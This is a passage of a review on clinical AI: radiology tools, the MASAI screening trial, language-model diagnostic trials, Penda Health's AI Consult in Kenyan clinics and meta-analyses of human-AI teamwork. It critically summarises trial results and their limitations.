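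Beforehand, most were willing to try the software. Four radiologists had tested it in 2021 and liked it. Consultants hoped it would ease the registrars' workload and show which scans to read first, and one registrar thought it would be "almost negligent not to look at it". But some already had doubts. "You could spend all day circling these things," said a consultant who had used similar tools.

While the software was being introduced, the main complaint was about its accuracy. One registrar called its method "a splatter approach". The software also added sets of images to every scan, and staff were told little about what to do with them. Several remembered one meeting or no training at all.

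A year later, some radiologists had found a limited use for the software, as a check after their own reading. One consultant usually wrote the report before looking at its output and rarely changed the report afterwards. Others had given up on it. One complained that it had circled faecal matter in the bowel, and another compared it to a "registrar with clever ideas, but they're all wrong".

The software also gave people who didn't trust it new checking to do, without removing any of their old tasks. One consultant held back finished reports for hours in case the software's results arrived late. Another said that radiologists feel legally obliged to review anything on the screen, so they can't ignore a false mark.

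| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 16 | 9 | 18 |
| Barriers identified | 56 | 55 | 82 |
| Barriers per interview | 3.5 | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| Helpful factors identified | 18 | 14 | 33 |
| Helpful factors per interview | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The total number of barriers was highest after the software's introduction, but the number per interview was highest during it. The decline in goodwill may therefore have partly reversed, although the counts depend on how the researchers divided interviewees' comments into separate barriers. Only nine people gave more than one interview, so some of the change over time may come from interviewing different people. The researchers did not measure the software's accuracy or the time radiologists spent on it.

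Naicker and colleagues conclude that early disappointment lasted even after some technical faults were fixed. They recommend running such software in "shadow mode" first, as in the silent trial of the Toronto kidney model. That would have exposed many of the false marks before anyone had to read them.

### Teleradiologists and a haemorrhage detector

Teleradiologists read scans sent from hospitals elsewhere, often in large numbers and at speed. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed 65 teleradiologists in an American network about software that marks possible bleeding on head CT scans. All 65 used the software in their routine work, and 23 were specialists in brain imaging.

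| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| False alarms are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| I trust the AI when it agrees with my interpretation | 50.8% |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |
| The AI has reduced my reading time | 10.8% |
| The extra time spent on false alarms outweighs the benefits | 33.8% |
| The AI reduces the risk that I will overlook a subtle haemorrhage on a busy shift | 35.4% |
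| I tend to check a scan less thoroughly if the AI labels it negative | 6.2% |
| I would recommend continuing to use the AI | 29.2% |

Respondents blamed many of the false alarms on harmless calcium deposits and on image distortions, such as those from patient movement. Del Gaizo and colleagues also point to low prevalence. They cite Scaringi and colleagues' "accuracy paradox", in which technically good software seems inaccurate because most of its alarms are false. Doctors had ordered the lung-clot scans because they suspected a clot, and about one in ten showed one. This higher prevalence helps to explain why radiologists confirmed 84% of the lung-clot software's positive results.

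Only two of the 65 trusted the software when it contradicted them. If radiologists believe software only when it agrees with them, it can reassure them but will rarely change a diagnosis. However, a radiologist who distrusts a mark can still look at the spot again and find a haemorrhage, which may be why a third thought the software made them less likely to overlook one. Looking again also has a drawback, as 31% said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions.

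The survey measured opinions, so it cannot show how often the software was wrong or whether it slowed anyone down. The questionnaire had not been formally validated, and radiologists with strong views may have been more likely to answer it. Few doctors would readily admit to checking scans less carefully, so the 6.2% is probably an underestimate. The results also combine "neutral" with "disagree", so the 81.5% who did not call the false alarms acceptable include some who were neutral.

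Brain-imaging specialists were more likely than other respondents to say that time spent on false alarms outweighed the benefits (52% against 24%, p = 0.03). The sample was small, so this difference needs confirmation.

### MASAI and the number of readers

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested the use of software to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software scored each mammogram in the AI group for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

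*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the final follow-up, which covers interval cancers. These appear after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

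| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 30% | 26% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

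Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false positives. The trial counted readings but didn't measure how long they took, so the time saved could be less than 44% if radiologists read more slowly when they are the only reader or have AI marks to check. But each reading would have to take 79% longer to cancel the saving.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, 82 compared with 93. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it narrowly did.

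The increase in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it comes mostly from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, not from the 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 had been about to cause symptoms, the number of interval cancers should have fallen much further. Most of the 76 would probably have been found at the next screening or later, and some might never have caused harm.

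The extra cancers found in the AI group were mainly small, invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. It may be right, but overdiagnosis would also produce small tumours. A fall in the number of cancers found in the AI group at the next screening round would be better evidence of benefit.

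MASAI also tested the risk scores, the marks and the change in the number of readers together. The workload fell because there were fewer second readings, but any of the three could have contributed to finding more cancers. Even so, MASAI is the best evidence in radiology that AI can reduce work without making care less accurate. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already started using AI in this way.

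### AI use and burnout in China

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* that burnout was slightly more common among radiologists who regularly or consistently used AI to interpret images. They surveyed 6,726 radiologists across China in 2023, 89% of those invited. Of the 3,017 who regularly or consistently used AI, 42.9% had burnout, compared with 37.3% of the others.

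AI users also read more images, a median of 131 a day compared with 100 for the others, and worked 45 hours a week instead of 40. They were much more likely to work in large tertiary hospitals. After Liu and colleagues weighted the groups to make them more alike, the gap shrank from 5.6 points to 2.3 (40.9% against 38.6%). It was still statistically significant, but the weighted AI group still read slightly more images and worked slightly longer hours.

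The odds of burnout were 17% higher for regular users and 39% higher for consistent users than for those who rarely or never used AI. Liu and colleagues argue that this gradient strengthens their finding, but it doesn't establish cause, because the busiest departments may both use AI most and exhaust their staff most. Radiologists reported their AI use and burnout at the same time, so exhausted radiologists may also be turning to AI for help, as the researchers acknowledge. Separating these explanations would require a study that measured burnout before and after the software arrived, ideally with random assignment.

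The association was much stronger among radiologists with low acceptance of AI, a rating based on their knowledge, confidence, attitude and willingness to learn. In this group, consistent users had 2.5 times the odds of burnout. Having to use a tool they dislike could cause burnout, but exhaustion may also make people view their tools more negatively.

By contrast, a second Chinese survey, by Fang and colleagues, found less burnout among radiologists who had used AI for longer, according to *Radiologist burnout*, a review that compares the two surveys. Radiologists may get used to AI over time, or those who found it exhausting may have stopped using it.

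### Does workload fall only when the workflow changes?

The Brisbane radiologists, the teleradiologists and the doctors diagnosing lung clots all still had to read every scan. Software that adds its findings to a complete human reading can save time only if it makes the radiologist read faster. This seems to happen in experiments. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance cut reading time by 27%. But they also cite a hospital study by Schmuelling and colleagues, which found that reporting was no faster nine months after the hospital introduced the software.

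In a study cited by Liu and colleagues, AI shortened the reading of normal chest X-rays and lengthened the reading of abnormal ones, which may partly explain the difference. False alarms would probably lengthen readings too, because the radiologist has to rule out each one. Radiologists who read a scan faster because the software found nothing also risk errors of omission, where they miss an abnormality that the software missed.

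Adding AI to the workflow can improve screening without reducing radiologists' work. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, AI acted as a third reader of mammograms alongside two radiologists who could not see its results. Mammograms that it scored above a set threshold went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This was better than conventional reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, but both radiologists still read everything and had extra cases to discuss. MASAI saved work because the software's score removed the need for a second reading. The European position paper also cites a non-randomised study of AI in breast screening in which reading work fell by 34%.

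These results support the idea that workload falls when hospitals remove a task, but no study has compared the same software with and without that change. The idea may also be hard to apply outside screening, because usually one radiologist is responsible for a head or chest scan and there is no second reading to cancel. Cancelling the only reading would mean that no doctor looked at the scan, which MASAI did not test.

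Even where AI reduces the number of readings, radiologists may not have less work. Guidelines now recommend breast screening for more age groups, which the German researchers expect to increase the workload. A programme could use the time AI saves to screen more women with the same staff, which might be good for patients but would leave radiologists as busy as before.

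## Language-model advice from test cases to Kenyan clinics

At one network of clinics in Nairobi, clinicians first had to press a button to get advice from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The version introduced in January 2025 instead checks their notes as they work and interrupts them if it detects a serious problem. Most research on such advice, however, concerns written test cases, and much of it concerns chatbots that doctors must choose to consult.

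### GPT-4 and 50 physicians

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 American physicians in November and December 2023. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference service UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Everyone had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

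For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored each part without knowing which group the physician was in. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better). GPT-4 alone, given a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand, had a median score of 92%.

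Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians might do better with training in how to write prompts. Of the 50 participants, 29 had never used a chatbot or used one less than once a month. The trial did not test this suggestion. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* points out that the trial did not establish that physicians were overconfident either. The scoring may also have favoured the model because it rewarded complete lists of findings, which a language model can write in seconds and a physician with six cases and one hour may cut short, so part of the gap may reflect more complete written answers rather than better diagnosis. Clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts of each case, so the model's score did not depend on taking a history.

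### What changed in later trials

Other randomised trials of open-ended diagnostic reasoning are more favourable to AI than Goh's, though Sánchez, writing in October 2026, still counts Goh's as the only one.

*From Tool to Teammate* responded directly to Goh's result by customising GPT-4 for joint work on a case. The clinician and the AI assessed the case separately, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians saw the AI's opinion before forming their own in one version and afterwards in the other.

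Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) used the newer GPT-5 in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. They recruited 97 doctors, mostly French and three-quarters of them kidney specialists, to diagnose complex kidney cases. Those in the AI group answered each case unaided, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answer. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three.

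The three trials can be compared by how much of the distance between unaided doctors and the model the assisted doctors covered:

Share of gap closed = (score with AI − score without AI) ÷ (score of AI alone − score without AI)

| Trial | Model | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, AI opinion first | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 85% | 90% | 67% |
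| *From Tool to Teammate*, AI opinion second | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% | 90% | 47% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% | 51% |

The scores are not comparable between trials because the cases and the scoring differ, and the shares are rough for the same reason. But *From Tool to Teammate* improved on Goh's result with the same generation of model, so better models cannot be the only reason that later trials look more favourable. The way the advice reached the doctor probably mattered too. The control groups also differed. Goh's could search the internet, which made AI's advantage harder to show, while Bentegeac and colleagues gave theirs no other resources.

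Results also depend on the task. In a later trial by Goh's group, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. *Calibrated Reliance* reports that GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) but added about two minutes per case.

Training may help too. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where physicians trained in AI literacy scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one.

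Models have also improved when working without clinicians. EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* reports on a study in which an advanced model did better than physicians across many reasoning tasks, including diagnosis and management planning. But Bentegeac and colleagues point out that in the review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models, the models beat humans in only 33% of head-to-head comparisons, and less often when the task was realistic and the clinicians were experienced.

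The doctors in the kidney trial still under-relied on GPT-5. When they were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, they corrected only 85 of 178 answers (48%). The trial doesn't show how well doctors resist wrong advice. Over-reliance seemed rare, with wrong advice spoiling only one of 69 answers that had been right at first, but the 69 seem to include answers where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor.

The AI group's accuracy rose from 25% before the suggestions to 58% after them. This gain probably overstates the benefit, because the control group reached 37% without any help. Doctors who expected a suggestion may have put less effort into their first answer, or the AI group may have been a little weaker by chance. The 20-point difference between the groups is the better estimate.

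### Wrong advice and convincing citations

Trials that deliberately put errors into AI advice test over-reliance more directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. All of them had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to judge AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into its advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted it, and those who got the flawed advice scored significantly lower. The training therefore did not fully protect them, but the trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether training helped.

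A common way to reduce errors is to have the model cite sources that doctors can check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, read CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

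Their reactions depended heavily on the citations:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Checking sources worked well when the sources plainly failed to support a wrong answer. When they appeared to support it, most doctors gave up a correct answer. The numbers in the lower row are small, and the researchers did not assign good or bad citations at random. Doctors who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources generously, so the citations may not have caused the switch. Showing some doctors a wrong answer with a plausible source, and others the same answer without one, would test this.

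### How often clinicians ask without a prompt

In all these trials, researchers presented the AI to doctors or told them it was available. Evidence on how often clinicians consult chatbots on their own initiative is weaker, and much of it comes from questionnaires given to people who had volunteered for a study of AI.

| Use of chatbots | Goh and colleagues, 50 American physicians, late 2023 | Bentegeac and colleagues, 97 mostly French doctors, published 2026 |
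|---|---|---|
| Never | 16% | 39% |
| At least weekly | 16% | 37% |
| Daily | Not asked separately | 14% |

The share of regular users is more than twice as high in the later group, but so is the share who had never used a chatbot. The two groups differ in country and specialty, so comparing them cannot show a trend. Neither questionnaire shows whether doctors used the chatbots for patients or for something else, such as writing emails.

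Clinic logs are better evidence than test cases. Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs the Nairobi clinics, introduced the first version of its tool, AI Consult, in February 2024. Clinicians had to click a button in the electronic health record and choose what they wanted feedback on. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* covers 258,106 visits over the next eight months. Clinicians used AI Consult in 21.7% of them, and the rate rose from 4% to 47% over the period. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) put adoption at about 60% in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, perhaps because they refer to a later month.

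Interviews with 42 staff suggested that clinicians decided whether to ask the language model for advice partly based on how complex a case seemed. The evaluation warns that overconfidence can lead clinicians to use such a tool too little, and it advises developers to find alternatives to having the tool wait for a request.

Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had asked for advice. The clinicians had left their notes unchanged in 62% of them. The advice followed local guidelines in 99% of cases, but 115 records (7.8%) contained a harmful recommendation, and 67 of these recommendations reached the final notes. However, in 118 records, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that was fully removed in the final version.

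Penda's own audit of 100 cases from the early months had found no unsafe advice. If the true rate was 7.8%, an audit of that size would find none by chance about once in 3,000 attempts. The two sets of reviewers probably used different standards, or the advice changed in the months between.

### From a button to a background check

Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised practice and treat everything from infections to chronic illness, often without a doctor to consult. Penda redesigned AI Consult so that they no longer had to ask for help. Korom and colleagues describe how the new version works:

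1. The clinician types in one of five fields of the record: the patient's main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines.
2. When the clinician moves on from that field, the software sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o. It adds instructions that describe Penda's clinics, summarise Kenyan guidelines and give examples of minor and serious problems.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.
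4. Green appears as a tick and needs no response. Yellow appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.
5. The clinician changes the entry or leaves it as it is. A change starts another check.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first planned to run the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. In testing, closing one red alert could set off another check on a half-written entry, which produced a string of pop-ups. Without the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming.

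Other problems appeared only in the clinics. When many clinicians used the tool at once, it became too slow to be useful, until engineers cut the average response time to less than three seconds. Penda also preferred the fast GPT-4o to slower reasoning models because late advice would have been of little use.

AI Consult is partly continuous. It reads the notes in stages during the visit and comments while the clinician works, but it has no access to the conversation. It is also proactive, because a red alert interrupts the clinician without a request. With the yellow bell, the software still starts the exchange, but the clinician chooses whether to continue it. This limits interruptions and the risk of alert fatigue.

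NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which an unrequested check helped catch a heart defect. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate and advised checking his heart. Njeri heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed the defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," Njeri said. Njeri also said the advice is useful about half the time and seldom wrong the rest of the time.

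### The 2025 study of errors

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, chosen by a method equivalent to random assignment. In total, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. For those 49, the software ran the same checks but hid the results, as in a silent trial. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579.

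A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They didn't know which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. In the main period, from March onwards, the results were:

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
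| History | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. These figures and the reductions in the table imply that raters found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% and 49%. UCSF CODEX's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* warns that the unusually high error rates and an unusual way of measuring errors may have inflated the benefit.

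The raters also agreed only modestly on what counted as an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They didn't know which group they were rating, so their disagreement should not have favoured either one.

A greater concern is that the raters saw only the notes. By the end of the study, notes averaged about 600 characters for clinicians with AI Consult and 490 for those without it. A clinician who asked about a symptom but didn't write it down would seem to have made an error, and the tool prompts clinicians to write such things down. Some of the fall in history-taking errors may therefore come from better record-keeping. This is less of a problem for treatment, because the prescription is part of the record.

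The tool did not clearly improve patients' recovery. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better (p = 0.23), and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Visits with the tool took longer, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

### What coaching changed

Penda's main measure of whether clinicians acted on warnings was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in at least one category was still red. At first it was 35–40% in both groups, even though only one group could see the warnings. Clinicians with the tool were mostly closing the pop-ups and carrying on.

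From March, Penda tried to change this. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others. Managers sent each clinician their left-in-red rate and their rank among peers, and publicly recognised those who used the tool well. They also asked clinicians to write notes during the visit, because some had been finishing them after the patient had collected the medicines. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

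The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards, and for diagnostic errors it was 6% and then 16%. Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because during the first month engineers also made the software faster and the red alerts more reliable, and changed the instructions to reduce needless warnings. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap. The clinicians who ignored the most warnings had not improved by the end, so the coaching seems to have worked mainly on those who were already willing to heed them.

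The share of visits whose first check came back red also fell from 45% to 35% with the tool, while it stayed at 45–50% without it. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid common mistakes. Clinicians may also have learned to write notes that the model would rate well. A green result still meant something for diagnosis, since physicians found errors more often in visits left red than in those left green (46% against 21%). For tests, the colour had no relationship to the error rate.

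OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis and reporting, and several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. According to OpenAI, Penda built AI Consult with the company that supplies its record system. Robert Korom of Penda told TIME, "We probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this."

### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

PATH (2025), a global health nonprofit, had already announced a separate trial to test whether AI Consult improved care. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report the results. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing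 emergency care, or harm such as a missed diagnosis.

| | 2025 study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Errors in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | No significant difference (2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without) |
| Extra coaching and incentives | Yes, from March | No |
| Median visit length with and without the tool | 16.4 and 13.0 minutes | 11 minutes in both groups |
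| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |

After statistical adjustment, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). Before adjustment, there were slightly more failures with the tool. The results differ because the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. At one clinic, for example, officers with the tool treated 1,088 patients and those without it treated 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. The adjusted comparison is fairer, but NPR's description of it as a 23% decrease in treatment failures leaves out the unadjusted result.

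The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which was ambitious. Their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients, so it rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Bilal Mateen of PATH, who worked on the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and were more likely to rate the diagnosis and the treatment plan as appropriate when the officer had the tool, with odds about 70% higher for each. The University of Birmingham reported this result under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, although the trial's main outcome did not improve.

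Both results can be true. In the 2025 study, raters found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but in the trial only about 2% of patients had a treatment failure. Most of the errors must therefore have had no effect that a patient would notice within two weeks, as expected where many illnesses clear up by themselves. Fixing the errors could still matter over a longer period. For instance, an unnecessary antibiotic rarely brings a patient back to the clinic, but it contributes to drug resistance.

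The trial may also have underestimated the tool's effect. It began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network. If the new random assignment ignored the old groups, some officers in the control group had just spent weeks working with AI Consult and may have kept the habits they learned. The officers with the tool also had no new incentives to heed its warnings. Among 1,000 visits with red alerts, they followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 92% of this advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. It considered the officers' response justified in only 28% of the visits.

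No serious harm was linked to the tool, but the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Running the model cost about four cents per patient, and antibiotic spending was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance for developing AI Consult but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

### Training models to speak up

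AI Consult is proactive because Penda wrote software that calls GPT-4o at set moments. Other researchers are trying to change when the advice arrives or what the model offers unprompted. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a voice assistant that supports physicians during a spoken consultation, which is closer to continuous interaction. Another language model plays the patient and answers only what the physician asks. The study measures how often physicians diagnose correctly and how often they submit a diagnosis that matches a wrong suggestion from the assistant.

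In *BehaviorSFT*, Kim, Hu and colleagues (2025) train the model itself to raise problems nobody asked about. They call a model reactive if it provides only the information requested, and proactive if it volunteers information, raises concerns or suggests actions. If a clinician asks whether a medication list is correct and the list includes a drug the patient is allergic to, a proactive model points out the allergy.

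A language model wrote the benchmark's 142,496 tasks from 6,876 published clinical cases. Some tasks contain planted errors, contradictions or omissions. In the training examples, each answer begins with a marker that labels it reactive or proactive. A model trained on these examples learns to choose the marker from the context and then answer accordingly.

On the proactive tasks, one small model scored 96.5% with this method and 95.0% with ordinary training on the same material. Another scored 94.7% with the method and 94.2% with ordinary training. Clinicians who didn't know which model had written the answers judged the new method's behaviour more realistic. The gains are small, ordinary training already did well on this test, and two physicians checked the tasks for only ten cases.

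Kim and colleagues tested the models on benchmark cases, not in live care. Their proactive tasks also start from a question or an instruction, so the exchange is still intermittent, although the model answers more than the user asked. The benchmark therefore doesn't test when to interrupt a clinician who has asked nothing, a decision that took Penda weeks of adjustment. Its cases also include planted errors, so it cannot show how many of a model's warnings would be false in a clinic where serious errors are rare.

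## Trust in experiments and reliance at work

Hospital logs can show how often clinicians follow an AI's advice, but not whether a clinician and an AI do better together than either would alone. Almost all the evidence on that question comes from experiments.

### Beating the human and beating both

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments covered many fields, and their participants included doctors, students and people paid to do small tasks online. Each experiment had to report how well people did alone (H), how well the AI did alone (AI) and how well they did together (HAI). Vaccaro and colleagues distinguish two standards of success:

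- Human augmentation: HAI > H
- Human-AI synergy: HAI > max(H, AI)

On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people without it (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of those without it. But people with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (interval 0.07 to 0.39).

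One experiment in the analysis used the same set-up for several tasks, two of which show how this happens. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to overrule it. The pooled results fit this idea, as combinations scored 0.46 standard deviations above people alone where people were stronger, and 0.54 below the AI alone where the AI was stronger. The diagnosis trials of language models resemble the hotel review task, since doctors using the model always scored below the model alone.

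The average loss is probably a little overstated. The baseline is the higher of two averages, and when the two are close, chance tends to inflate the higher one. Synergy is also a demanding standard for medicine, where a hospital usually cannot let software decide alone. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that augmentation is the appropriate measure in such settings, and add that a person who prevents rare but very serious errors may be worth including even if the AI is more accurate on average.

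In October 2026 the same researchers published an update restricted to generative AI, in which AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outscored people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but scored 0.35 below the better of people alone and AI alone. The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, about 9% of the total, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. Humans checked the agents' work on 30 papers at each stage. The pattern still matches the 2024 result, even though the two analyses share almost no studies.

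Very little of this evidence comes from live care. Most researchers in the 2024 analysis used their own platforms and materials, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these set-ups may not resemble practical use. The requirement to measure the AI alone also tends to exclude trials with patients, because hospitals rarely let an AI treat anyone by itself. In more than 95% of the comparisons, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, which is closer to how the Swedish breast-screening trial saved work. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results, but the analysis cannot show that it caused them.

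### Trust scores and decisions on 21 cases

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) measured trust and behaviour separately in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. They recruited 59 self-reported registered nurses and nine self-reported physicians through a paid online panel. Each participant assessed 21 short invented cases, along with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation for each. The researchers made the advice correct in ten cases and deliberately wrong in 11.

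For each case, participants accepted or rejected the advice. They also rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. The trust score was the average of these ratings. After giving the ratings, they learned whether the advice was correct and gained or lost ten points.

| | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 680 | 748 |
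| Accepted | 568 (84%) | 374 (50%) |
| Rejected or left unanswered | 112 (16%) | 374 (50%) |
| Estimated trust score, nurse with an easier case | 4.8 | 4.0 |

Participants made the right choice 66% of the time. Rejecting all the advice would have been right 52% of the time, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Their trust scores also fell sharply on the fifth case, the first with wrong advice, before anyone had told them it was wrong.

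Choudhury and colleagues conclude that lower trust in wrong advice doesn't necessarily lead people to reject it, but the averages don't clearly show a mismatch between trust and acceptance. A trust score of 4.0 is the midpoint of the scale, and undecided people might well accept about half the advice. The researchers didn't test whether individuals accepted advice they distrusted. The trust score also includes the stated likelihood of acting on the advice, so it partly measures intended reliance.

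The 50% acceptance rate is still a concern, because participants soon had good reason to doubt this AI. But they lost only points when they accepted wrong advice, and nurses were judging diagnoses they might not make at work. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their result with a study by Küper and colleagues of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI overall. How much people rely on advice seems to depend heavily on who they are and what they are judging.

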